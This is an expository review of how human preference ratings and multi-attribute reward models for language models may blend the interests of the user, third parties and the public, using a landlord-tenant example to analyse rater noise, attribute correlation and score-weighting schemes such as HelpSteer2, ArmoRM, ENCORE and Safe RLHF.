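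Tone is a further complication, because a reply can acknowledge someone's feelings while still telling them they are wrong. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) took replies that blamed the person asking and rewrote them to engage more with that person's side, keeping the verdict the same. They showed both versions to 200 outsiders. The rewrites of human comments scored 1.50 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale. The chatbot replies were gentler to begin with, and their rewrites scored only 0.13 points higher.

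The participants also answered two more questions about each pair, on a scale from −2 (definitely the original) to +2 (definitely the rewrite):

| Question | Human replies | Chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|
| Which reply would the person asking be more likely to listen to? | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Which writer would you rather go to with a problem of your own? | 0.99 | 0.20 |

The first is a forecast about the user, and the second puts the rater in the user's position. The answers were almost the same. Among participants who thought the person asking was in the wrong, the preference for rewritten human comments was slightly stronger, at 1.17 and 1.09, so these outsiders weren't simply siding with the person asking. No question was about the person on the other side of the dispute. Isley and colleagues show that an experiment on standpoints has to separate an answer's tone from its verdict. Otherwise,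 raters who seem to prefer being told they are right may only prefer being spoken to kindly.

### Refusals and reward models

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared people's reactions to refusals with the scores of six reward models, including GPT-4o acting as a judge. Each of the 480 participants received innocent-looking questions with a motive to act out. For example, a participant asking for classic jokes might play a humorist compiling a book or someone looking for jokes to use against particular groups. The replies ranged from a flat refusal to full compliance, and the participants gave 3,840 sets of ratings.

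The human raters liked full compliance best, whatever the motive. Among the refusals, they preferred partial compliance, which gives general information without usable details and doesn't say that it is a refusal. It lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did. The reward models often gave partial compliance the lowest score of any refusal, and several ranked a flat refusal first when the motive was malicious.

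The results don't establish that the participants rated responses for the user and the reward models rated them for the public. The public would have reason to prefer that someone with bad intentions get a flat refusal, but the reward models disagreed with one another, and two of them ranked full compliance first on openly harmful requests regardless of motive. Partial compliance is also vague by design, so a reward model could rate it lower because vague answers are unhelpful to the user. In that case, the participants and the reward model would disagree about how to serve the same person.

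Having participants act out a motive is a weaker form of the substitution test, since it changes the user's wishes while keeping the reply fixed. Motive alone explained almost none of the variation in ratings, although participants playing malicious users reacted more negatively to refusals than those playing innocent ones. Zheng and colleagues couldn't confirm that participants stayed in character, so the small effect could mean either that motive hardly matters or that many participants ignored the one they were given.

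### Who the raters are

Two raters may disagree about letter A because of who they are rather than whom they are judging for. A religious rater and a secular one could both be thinking of the tenant and still disagree about what would harm the tenant.

In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100, and collected demographic details and psychological measures for each person. These traits alone explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings. Letting the effect of one trait depend on others, so that education could matter more for some people than others, raised this to 6.9%. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27.3%.

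These figures make rater identity a weak explanation for most disagreement, but they are only weak evidence that standpoint explains it instead. Li and colleagues point out that their design limited how much rater traits could explain, because most of the variation lay between prompts. They also told participants to use their own values and didn't specify whose harm to count. The unexplained part could include differences in standpoint, unmeasured traits and error, in unknown proportions.

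### Unstable answers and different readings

Some raters may have no settled view to report. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared the ratings that the same person gave to near-identical items. They counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, which was true of 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One PRISM rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms rater scored one request to sabotage a nuclear reactor at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

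In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Filtering out the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. An experimenter who found a difference of that size between two groups judging on behalf of different people would have to check that one group didn't just contain more inconsistent raters.

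However, changes of standpoint can also make ratings unstable. One PRISM rater gave 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer can look balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater has in mind. A rater who thought of the landlord on Monday and the tenant on Thursday would produce the same pattern. But this can't account for most of the 44 inconsistent repeats that Ghafouri and colleagues classified in PRISM, because they attributed 25 to raters having no real preference, often about content as trivial as a greeting.

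The opposite case is a rater who is consistent but reads the question in an unusual way. "Helpful" may mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another, and each can rate consistently over time. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that consistency checks can't detect this. The same is true of a rater who always reads "helpful" as "helpful to the tenant", so the ratings could mix standpoints even if every rater passed the checks.

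Such readings are hard to find after the fact. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three mental-health experts rated the same AI responses. One expert's ratings for how well the responses kept to professional boundaries averaged 3.8, and another's averaged 2.1. The paper attributes this to different standards and notes that when the first expert gave a 4, the second gave a 2 in 96% of cases. But the second expert gave a 2 to 92% of all responses, so the 96% mostly reflects that habit. The experts clearly used the scale differently, but these figures don't show whether they would have ranked the responses differently or had different people in mind.

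Filtering out careless raters, like filtering for agreement, can also remove a standpoint. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose collecting labels from ordinary users by showing them answers from a stronger model and a weaker one. They assume that user j picks the stronger model's answer to prompt x with probability

1/2 + η_j × (p(x) − 1/2)

where p(x) is the share of the whole population that would prefer it, and η_j, between 0 and 1, is how attentive the user is. Suppose the population prefers the stronger model's answers 70% of the time. A user who considers how the answers affect other people, and on that basis finds the two models equally good, will pick the stronger model half the time. The formula then gives an attentiveness of 0, the same as for someone who tosses a coin, and the developer would discard that user's labels. Cai and Li's method may well improve labels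 on questions where everyone should agree, but it has no way to represent a careful rater who is judging for somebody else.

### How much disagreement noise can produce

Even a rater with a firm preference and a fixed standpoint makes mistakes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people asked to repeat a choice made the same one 68% of the time overall. The rate was 73.9% for choices they had first called "much better" and 58.6% for those they had called "slightly better".

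A simple model shows what this means for an experiment on standpoints. Suppose each rater has a stable preference but reports the wrong one with probability e. Ignoring ties, two choices by the same rater agree if both are right or both are wrong:

P(agree) = (1 − e)² + e²

Setting this equal to 0.68 gives e = 0.2. Even two people with identical preferences and the same standpoint would then disagree 32% of the time. So if labels made for the landlord and for the tenant differed on a third of pairs, that alone would not be evidence that standpoint matters. The 68% is uncertain because it comes from ten people, so a new experiment would need to measure its own agreement rate.

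### A decisive experiment

To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to vary the standpoint independently of everything else. The best design would cross the following:

| What to vary | Conditions | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Standpoint | The user's wishes, the user's interests, a named third party's interests, the public's interests, or no instruction | Shows whether whose interest counts changes the rating, and what raters do if left alone |
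| Attribute | Helpfulness and factual accuracy | Accuracy should not change with standpoint |
| Prompt | Interests conflict, as with the landlord's letters, or coincide, as with algebra | A standpoint effect should appear mainly where interests conflict |
| Rater | Landlords, tenants and people who are neither | Separates who is rating from whom they are rating for |
| Question | "How good is this for the tenant?" and "How would the tenant rate this?" | Separates a judgment of interest from a forecast |
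| Repetition | The same pair again, from the same standpoint or a new one | Measures noise separately from standpoint |

The experimenter should assign standpoints at random and vary tone and verdict independently. Every rater would see each answer with the same background facts, including the relevant law. Having real users and real third parties rate some of the answers would also help. An experiment like the one on real conflicts could invite the other person in the dispute to take part, with both people's consent, though those who agreed might be unusually willing to reconcile.

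The main result would be how often a change of standpoint reverses the preferred answer, compared with how often a plain repeat does. An average shift in scores isn't enough, since it may leave the preferred answer unchanged. Suppose standpoint truly reverses the preference in a share q of pairs, and raters make errors 20% of the time. The rate of disagreement between standpoints would be

0.32 × (1 − q) + 0.68 × q = 0.32 + 0.36q

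Noise therefore hides much of the effect. If standpoint reversed 28% of preferences, disagreement would rise only from 32% to 42%. Detecting that rise reliably (with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level) would take about 360 comparisons from the same standpoint and another 360 across standpoints, and more if each person supplied many of them. Scores for individual answers would need many raters too. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Broukhim and colleagues found a reliability of only 0.24 for a single reader's rating and 0.74 for the average of about nine. Nine raters for each of three standpoints would mean 27 ratings per answer for each attribute.

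If standpoint matters, then when interests conflict, changing the standpoint should reverse preferences about helpfulness more often than repeating the same question does. When interests coincide, it should reverse them no more often. Landlords and tenants should mostly agree when they judge for the same person. Accuracy ratings should stay the same throughout. If they shifted, the most likely explanation would be that sympathy was affecting raters' judgment of the facts, and the helpfulness results would then be suspect too.

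The condition with no instruction matters as much as the others, because raters might judge for the tenant only when told to. If some uninstructed raters were thinking of the tenant, the group's average scores for the landlord's letters would fall between those of raters told to judge for the landlord and those of raters told to judge for the tenant. With enough such pairs, an experimenter could estimate the mix of standpoints from some pairs and check whether it predicts the ratings of the rest, allowing for the possibility that the mix varies by prompt. Raters could also report whom they had in mind, but only after rating, since asking earlier might change their ratings. If the uninstructed averages matched those of raters told to judge for the user, ordinary helpfulness labels would already be made almost entirely for the user, and separate heads would have no mixture of standpoints to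 separate.

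## Why separating attributes does not separate standpoints

If ordinary helpfulness labels do mix standpoints, making the attribute heads more distinct would not separate those standpoints. It would address attribute entanglement, which is the tendency of two heads' scores, such as those for helpfulness and correctness, to rise and fall together across many answers. Standpoint mixing happens inside a single head, and either problem can occur without the other.

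### How closely the ratings move together

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA measured the correlation between each attribute's rating and the helpfulness rating. A correlation of 1 means two ratings rise and fall together in a perfect linear relation, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

| Correlation with helpfulness | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 |
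| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 |

In HelpSteer2, correctness accounts for 89% of the variation in helpfulness (0.943 squared) and verbosity for less than 1%. Wang and colleagues think correctness matters more in the newer dataset because stronger models wrote the answers. Nearly all the answers were coherent, averaging 3.64 out of 4, so helpfulness depended more on factual accuracy.

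Part of the 0.943 correlation between helpfulness and correctness probably comes from the raters. Each rater gave all five ratings for an answer, and agreement between two raters, measured by kappa, was about 0.79 for both attributes. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of three such ratings should have a correlation of 3 × 0.79 / (1 + 2 × 0.79) = 0.92 with the average from three new raters. If raters' errors on the two attributes were independent, 0.92 would also be the highest possible correlation between the attributes, even if their true values matched perfectly. The actual correlation is slightly higher, so a rater who marked an answer unusually low for correctness probably tended to mark it low for helpfulness too. The margin is small, and the calculation treats kappa as a measure of reliability. The result also doesn't show whether, for example, the rater was harsh, believed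 something false or was thinking of a different person.

### What the objectives share inside the model

Entanglement can also arise inside the reward model. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained six small base models (up to 1.7 billion parameters) on the helpful half of Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, the harmless half, or both. They used three random seeds for each combination, which produced 54 models. They then picked out the 10% of neurons (single internal units) with the highest average activation on the relevant data.

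The helpful-only and harmless-only models had about half of these neurons in common, counting neurons in both sets as a share of those in either. Picking neurons at random, with the same number in each layer, gave 30%. To find out whether the shared neurons mattered, Tanwar and Atanasova set different groups of neurons to zero in the models trained on both halves:

| Neurons switched off | Accuracy on harmlessness tasks | Accuracy on helpfulness tasks |
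|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 50.5% |
| Shared | down 10.0 points | down 4.4 points |
| Harmlessness only | down 1.2 points | down 0.8 points |
| Helpfulness only | no change | down 0.8 points |

With an overlap of one half, the shared group is about twice as large as each of the others, which hardly explains a loss eight times as big. Such interventions are better evidence than calculating what each part contributes to the score. *reward-lens* reports that calculated contributions did not predict causal importance in two production reward models.

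Tanwar and Atanasova also copied the shared neurons' activations from each specialist model into the mixed one. On harmlessness tasks, the two sets of activations mostly changed accuracy in opposite directions. They scored −0.50 on a scale from −1 (always opposite) to 1 (always the same), compared with +0.38 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks the score was only −0.04, compared with +0.09 for random neurons, so the evidence of conflict comes mainly from harmlessness tasks.

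They also conclude that each objective's neurons often suppress the other objective, because switching off the helpful-only model's main neurons raised its accuracy on harmlessness tasks by about 5 points. This evidence is weaker, because almost any damage to the model would have raised its score. When the right choice was to refuse a dangerous request, the intact model picked the refusal 0.2% of the time, while guessing would give 50%.

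The experiment compared separate models that each gave one score, and larger models may keep the objectives further apart. But even if the single-score models had shared no neurons, the harmless-only model could still have learned about harm to the user from some raters and harm to third parties from others, because Anthropic had let the raters decide what "harmful" meant.

Another method, probing, tests whether a model's internal vector contains enough information to predict a given attribute. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this, MRMBench, in *Probing Preference Representations*. They froze each reward model and trained a small classifier on its final hidden vector to predict an answer's label. The harmlessness labels came from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the labels for the other five attributes came from HelpSteer.

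No model ranked high on all six attributes. In the harder version, with three classes per attribute, the 8-billion-parameter GPM-Llama-3.1 led the main comparison on harmlessness (87.3%) and correctness (51.5%), while the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 led on complexity (61.3%) and verbosity (66.6%). Models can therefore represent one attribute well and another badly, so the attributes aren't completely entangled. Some of the accuracies mean little, though. In the easier two-class version, five different models all scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which suggests that their classifiers just predicted the most common label. Even a classifier that predicted HelpSteer's helpfulness labels perfectly would reproduce whatever mix of standpoints went into them.

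### Four reasons why heads rise and fall together

Correlated heads have at least four possible causes, which often occur together.

| Cause | Test | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers tend to be good in several ways | Edit one property of an answer and ask for new ratings | Only the ratings for that property change |
| Raters carry one overall impression from item to item | Give each attribute to a different rater | The correlation falls |
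| The heads use shared representations | Compare the heads' correlation with the labels' correlation on the same new answers | The heads are more closely correlated than the labels |
| Raters take one standpoint throughout | Assign the same raters another standpoint | Ratings that depend on standpoint move together, and accuracy stays the same |

Real differences in quality can explain much of the correlation between attribute scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score student essays. On the Portuguese essays, sub-scores for different skills had average correlations of 0.48 to 0.79, depending on the judge. Sunkavalli attributes most of this to students who write well in one respect also writing well in others. Adjusting statistically for essay quality and the judges' harshness lowered the average to 0.26.

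That remainder is an estimate of the halo effect, in which one general impression influences every rating. Asking for each sub-score in a separate request cut it roughly in half, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16 among the six cheaper models. Separate requests may not remove the effect entirely. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) reports rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria, including safety and style, when older language models judged chatbots. Scoring the criteria one at a time changed the raw scores a lot but left the chatbots in the same order.

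Editing answers can separate real quality from confusion between criteria. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used 18 kinds of edit, each aimed at one aspect of a text, and found that language models confused the criteria. *RATE* (2024) applies the same idea to reward models. Helpful answers may score higher only because they also differ in other ways, so the method estimates how much the reward changes when only one attribute changes.

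When a rater scores several attributes from the same standpoint, the result is easy to mistake for a halo effect. A rater thinking of the landlord might give letter A high marks for helpfulness, tone and length, while a rater thinking of the tenant gives it low marks for all three. Giving each attribute to a different rater would weaken the correlation whether it came from a halo or a shared standpoint. Assigning standpoints to raters can distinguish the two, because a halo should also affect accuracy ratings.

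Attribute labels may mix standpoints less than this suggests. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), language models judged pairs of answers overall and, separately, on 87 attributes. When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. Seven people showed the same pattern on 21 contested pairs, agreeing 92.8% of the time on attributes but only 57.6% on the winner. Much of the disagreement over winners therefore seems to come from how judges weigh attributes.

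This is evidence against widespread mixing, but many of the attributes, such as specificity, don't depend on standpoint. Judges will also agree if they all think of the user. When judges picked different winners, they agreed 91.5% of the time on harmfulness but only 64.2% of the time on factual accuracy, which doesn't depend on standpoint. Disagreement about an attribute is therefore a poor measure of mixing.

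### Mixing without correlation, and correlation without mixing

In a hypothetical case, half the raters judge four new letters from the landlord's standpoint and half from the tenant's. They rate each letter on helpfulness and on whether its length is right, and both ratings depend on the standpoint.

| Letter | Helpfulness, landlord | Helpfulness, tenant | Helpfulness head | Length, landlord | Length, tenant | Length head |
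|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The helpfulness head gives letters 1 and 2 the same score, although letter 1 is much better for the landlord and letter 2 is much better for the tenant. A developer checking for entanglement would find nothing wrong, because the correlation between the two heads is exactly zero. The averaging has also hidden some entanglement, since the correlation between helpfulness and length is +0.5 for the landlord alone and −0.5 for the tenant alone.

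Now suppose a landlord asks how much notice the law requires, and every rater judges the answers for the landlord.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Correctness | Helpfulness minus correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Here the correlation is 0.96 without any mixing, because correct answers are more useful to someone who needs to know the law. Subtracting the correctness score brings the correlation to zero, but it also ranks answer 2, which is mostly correct and fairly helpful, below answer 4, which is neither.

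### What decorrelation can and cannot repair

Decorrelation is useful when a head depends on something it shouldn't. ArmoRM's verbosity correction does this by subtraction, which makes sense if raters were rewarding length for its own sake. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes how to edit the reward head directly, by finding a direction in the hidden vector that varies with an unwanted attribute and adjusting the head along it. The method chooses the adjustment that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on preference data within a fixed limit. Because accuracy is measured against those preferences, the limit also helps preserve any mixture of standpoints in them.

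Subtracting one head from another can't undo mixing either. Suppose a share p of the raters judged both attributes for the landlord and the rest judged both for the tenant. Write L₁ and L₂ for the landlord's scores on the two attributes, and T₁ and T₂ for the tenant's. For any λ,

h₁ − λh₂ = p × (L₁ − λL₂) + (1 − p) × (T₁ − λT₂)

The adjusted head still gives the landlord a weight of p and the tenant a weight of 1 − p.

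Subtraction can recover one group's score from two heads for the same attribute if the developer knows each group's share of each head's labels. If landlord raters supplied 70% of the labels for one helpfulness head (h₁) and 40% for another (h₂), then 2h₁ − h₂ equals the landlord's score. For letter A, that gives 2 × 0.66 − 0.42 = 0.90. The developer can't work out these shares from correlations between heads, and nobody has published them for ArmoRM's two helpfulness heads.

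### Fit to a particular person

For *PersonaFeedback*, a study of personalisation, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) collected 8,298 pairs of answers, each with a profile of the user asking the question. Nine people chose the answers that were most helpful and best suited to that user. The researchers then used Dorka's reward model to score the answers on HelpSteer2's five attributes. Across the pooled answers, no attribute correlated much with the raters' choices. Tao and colleagues take this to mean that personalisation captures something the five attributes don't.

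Their other results show a closer relationship within pairs, where the chosen answer had the higher helpfulness score 70% of the time for questions written for a particular user and 73% for general questions. The rates were similar for the other four attributes. Both results can be true because pooling compares answers to different questions. Suppose every chosen answer scored 0.1 higher than its rival, while scores across all the questions had a standard deviation of 0.5. The chosen answer would have the higher score in every pair, but the pooled correlation between score and being chosen would be only (0.1 / 2) / 0.5 = 0.10.

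General scores miss some of what suits a particular user. On the hardest user-specific pairs, helpfulness identified the chosen answer only 65% of the time, though human raters also agreed less on those pairs. ArmoRM's combined score picked the right answer in 82.9% of the easiest general pairs but only 54.2% of the easiest user-specific ones, barely better than guessing.

However, the profile always describes the person asking. Tao and colleagues varied which user the answer should suit, but never asked raters to judge from the standpoint of a third party or the public. One landlord may prefer a formal letter and another a friendly one, and a reward model could learn both preferences without learning how either letter affects the tenant.

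## How combining scores weighs people's interests

A developer has to combine the heads' scores into one number before training a chatbot, whatever the heads have learned. The weights used to combine them seem to reflect a judgment about attributes, such as how much correctness matters compared with brevity. If the attributes favour different people, the weights also affect how much one person's interests count against another's.

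An attribute can favour one party in two ways. Most of its labels may come from one standpoint, as when nearly all raters judge how helpful a letter is to the landlord. It may also measure something that mainly benefits one party. Landlords and tenants should agree on how accurate letter A is, but its false claims mostly hurt the tenant, so a higher weight on accuracy protects the tenant.

When labels lean towards one standpoint, the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose head k has weight w_k, the weights sum to one, and a share p_k of the head's raters judged for the landlord while the rest judged for the tenant. If each head learns the mean of its labels, the landlord's total weight is

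sum over k of w_k × p_k

In an invented example, 90% of the helpfulness raters and 20% of the safety raters judged on the landlord's behalf, and the rest judged on the tenant's. With weights of 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on safety, the landlord's total weight is 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62. Changing the weights to 0.3 and 0.7 lowers it to 0.41. A developer who made this change only to make the chatbot safer would also have given the tenant most of the weight. If the landlord's share were the same in both heads, changing the weights would not affect the balance between the two people.

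### HelpSteer2's weights

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA published the weights for combining the scores from their 70-billion-parameter HelpSteer2 model. These weights can be applied to an example from the rating guidelines. A user pastes a paragraph about a song and asks whether it contains any religious comments, yes or no. One answer is "No", and the other is a full sentence saying that there are none.

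| Attribute | Weight | Rating of "No" | Contribution | Rating of the sentence | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 4 | 2.60 | 3 | 1.95 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 4 | 3.20 | 4 | 3.20 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 4 | 1.80 | 4 | 1.80 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | 0 | 0.00 | 2 | −0.80 |
| Total | | | 7.60 | | 6.70 |

"No" wins by 0.9. The verbosity penalty adds 0.8 to its lead, more than helpfulness adds, and complexity reduces the lead by 0.55. Only the user has a stake in this answer, so the weights compare things that matter to one person.

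The same penalty has a different effect on the landlord's request. Suppose the chatbot drafts letter B with and without the paragraph explaining that the tenant can refuse, and the paragraph raises the verbosity rating from 1 to 3. Including it lowers the combined score by 0.8, as much as losing a point of correctness would. The landlord could do without the paragraph but the tenant needs it, so the penalty on verbosity counts against the tenant's interest.

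Wang and colleagues used all five weights only to test the reward model. To train chatbots, they kept the first three, which give scores of 7.6 and 6.95 in the yes-or-no example. Dropping the other two removes the direct penalty for length, but the tenant's paragraph would still lower the letter's score by 0.65 if it made the letter one point less helpful to the landlord.

The weights came from a search for the set that did best on RewardBench, so it matters whose standpoint the benchmark's labels reflect, and no single standpoint fits all of them. Two of the four main categories compare chat answers by quality, presumably for the person asking. A third covers mathematics and code, where a correct solution is correct for everybody. The safety category mostly rewards refusals of dangerous or offensive requests, which could protect the user or someone else. The overall score is the plain average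 of the four, so adding a fifth category could change the best weights, and therefore how much the tenant's paragraph lowers a response's score. The benchmark score also doesn't depend on the stakes. Within a category, preferring an answer that mildly annoys a user can lower accuracy as much as preferring one that ruins a stranger.

*RewardBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, presents evaluation as a chance to learn which values reward models embed. Wang and colleagues used the benchmark to choose the weights, and they justify the weights only by their performance on that benchmark.

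The search also determines the weights only loosely. For the 340-billion-parameter model, trained on the same ratings, it gave correctness a weight of 0.74 but helpfulness apparently only 0.3 (the paper prints "0, 3"). The two ratings are so closely correlated that many ways of dividing weight between them probably fit the benchmark about equally well. Those divisions would give letter A different scores, however, because it is helpful to the landlord but inaccurate.

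Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, object that choosing weights on a benchmark risks leaking test data into the model. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, report that reward models score about 20 points lower on their benchmark, which uses new human prompts, than on the original RewardBench. But they designed the new benchmark to be harder, so the drop doesn't measure how much tuning had inflated the old scores.

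### Weights learned from pooled preferences

ArmoRM's gating network learned to set weights for each prompt from about a million preference pairs in ten datasets. UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated, supplied 340,000 pairs, Anthropic's helpful and harmless data 157,000, and PKU-SafeRLHF about 30,000. Wang and colleagues, who built ArmoRM, list the datasets but mention no rebalancing. If training drew on all pairs equally, the larger a dataset was, the more its raters' choices affected the weights.

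Suppose two of the datasets contained similar prompts about disputes between neighbours, one with 90,000 pairs labelled by which response suits the user better and the other with 10,000 labelled by which suits the neighbour better. The gating network's only input is the prompt, so it can't weight the heads differently for the two sets, and it would mostly fit the larger one. Adding pairs to the smaller set would shift weight towards whichever heads best predict what suits the neighbour. An engineer could add pairs just to improve coverage, without knowing that this changed how much neighbours' interests count.

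For the landlord's request, the weights would depend on which training prompts it resembles. If it resembles an ordinary writing task, GPT-4's ratings probably matter most. If it resembles the hostile requests in the safety datasets, the judgments of raters who were looking for harm would matter more. The list of datasets is public, but it doesn't show whom those raters had in mind.

### ENCORE and the spread of scores

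Li, Chen and colleagues propose a method called ENCORE, which sets the weights by a formula. They picked ten safety rules with GPT-4's help and had a Llama 3 model score about 70,000 pairs of answers on each rule, from 0 to 1. They then calculated the entropy H of each rule's scores across the dataset. Entropy is zero if every answer gets the same score and highest if all the possible scores are equally common. The weight of rule k is

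w_k = e^(−H_k / 2) / sum over j of e^(−H_j / 2)

where the 2 is an adjustable setting. Rules with widely spread scores therefore count for less. The reason is empirical: on PKU-SafeRLHF, a rule's entropy had a correlation of −0.96 with how often the rule picked the answer that people had preferred. On RewardBench's safety tasks, ENCORE scored 88.5, against 85.5 for equal weights and 86.0 for a gating network like ArmoRM's.

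This formula doesn't directly reduce the weight of ratings on which standpoints conflict. A single model gives all the scores, and entropy measures how those scores vary from answer to answer, not how much raters disagree about one answer. Landlords and tenants could disagree about every letter without changing the entropy. A conflict could affect the weights only indirectly, for instance if the model judged on behalf of different people on different prompts and its scores spread out as a result.

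The formula can still favour some people over others. Suppose every letter scores 0.9 for fairness to the landlord, while scores for fairness to the tenant are split evenly among 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The entropies are 0 and 1.10, so the landlord's rule gets a weight of 0.63 and the tenant's 0.37. Yet the landlord's score never varies, so the tenant's rule alone determines which letter scores highest. Li, Chen and colleagues think a capable model would rarely give constant scores, and that if it did, the scores might reflect real confidence.

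Nearly constant scores are more likely, and they matter because the rules, such as those on personal data, intellectual property and public health, protect different people. If few answers infringe copyright, that rule has low entropy, and copyright holders get a high weight on the rare occasions when an answer does infringe. People whom answers treat well and badly about equally often get a lower weight. The supporting theorem doesn't justify this weighting, because it covers only rules whose scores don't distinguish better answers from worse ones, and evenly spread scores can rank answers perfectly.

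### Pragma-VL and disagreement between runs

*Pragma-VL* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives less weight to contested scores when training chatbots that take images as well as text. GPT-4o scores each answer from −2 to 2 for helpfulness and for harmlessness. It also chooses one of five pairs of weights for these scores, from (1, 0) for a completely harmless query to (0, 1) for one that asks for something clearly dangerous. Wen and colleagues repeat this five times, take the most common scores, and shift the weights towards the attribute on which the five runs agreed more. A reward model then learns to predict the two scores and their weighted total together, and the chatbot trains on the total. On clear-cut pairs of answers, the predicted total gave the same ranking as the labels 96.3% of the time.

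Suppose a landlord uploads a photo of the lease and asks for the letter, and GPT-4o chooses weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness. All five runs give letter A a 2 for helpfulness. For harmlessness, three runs give it 0, and two that consider the tenant give it −2. With average scores, the total would be 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.16. But the vote selects the most common harmlessness score, 0, and the disagreement moves the weights a random distance towards (1, 0). If they move halfway, to (0.85, 0.15), the total is 1.70. The tenant's interests count for less both because the vote discards the two low scores and because harmlessness loses weight.

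The adjustment would favour the tenant if the runs disagreed more about helpfulness. It also does not change weights of (0.5, 0.5), which GPT-4o is supposed to choose for real dilemmas. Wen and colleagues treat variation between runs as uncertainty, which is reasonable as long as the scores in every run concern the same person's interests. They are unusually open about the weights, since the instructions specify when to use each pair, but the choice depends on how risky the query is, not on who is at risk. If GPT-4o classed a letter to a tenant as completely harmless, harm to the tenant would have no weight.

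### A limit on harm

An older approach avoids choosing weights by setting a limit. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, which they call cost. Raters marked an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and a cost above zero means the answer is harmful. They originally aimed to maximise helpfulness while keeping every answer's cost at zero or below, a rule under which no benefit to a user could justify a harmful answer.

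Dai and colleagues found it hard to guarantee this for every possible answer, so they limited the average instead:

maximise average helpfulness, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0

A larger d makes the limit stricter. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this an expected safety constraint because only the average cost has to stay below the threshold. When d is zero, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +6 satisfy the constraint, because their average is −0.3. If the tenth answer is the landlord's letter, the tenant isn't helped by the other nine being harmless.

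Training applies the limit through a weighted sum, helpfulness − λ × cost. The algorithm raises λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below. The developers choose d, but λ also depends on the training prompts. More dangerous prompts would tend to raise λ and make the chatbot more cautious about the landlord's letter too. Dai and colleagues publish the harm categories, so a reader can see which harms count, but not how a harm to the user compares with a harm to someone else.

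Later versions change how the limit works. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the trained model stays within it. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off as the model generates text. Both still use a single score for harm to everyone.

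### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The best-known argument for adding up people's interests is a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns prospects, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and it has four premises:

- Each person's preferences between prospects follow the axioms of expected utility, so person i ranks prospects by the average of some utility U_i.
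- The social ranking, which here is the developer's, follows the same axioms.
- If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is the social ranking.
- Everyone uses the same probabilities.

The social ranking then has to follow

V = constant + sum over i of w_i × U_i

In outline, the proof starts from the third premise, which implies that V can depend only on people's utilities. A fair coin toss between two prospects gives each person the average of their two utilities, and by the second premise its value of V must be the average of the two prospects' values. A function that preserves averages in this way is a weighted sum of the utilities plus a constant. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) also requires the social ranking to treat people symmetrically, which makes the weights equal. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023)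 lets the weights differ and adds a condition that keeps them positive.

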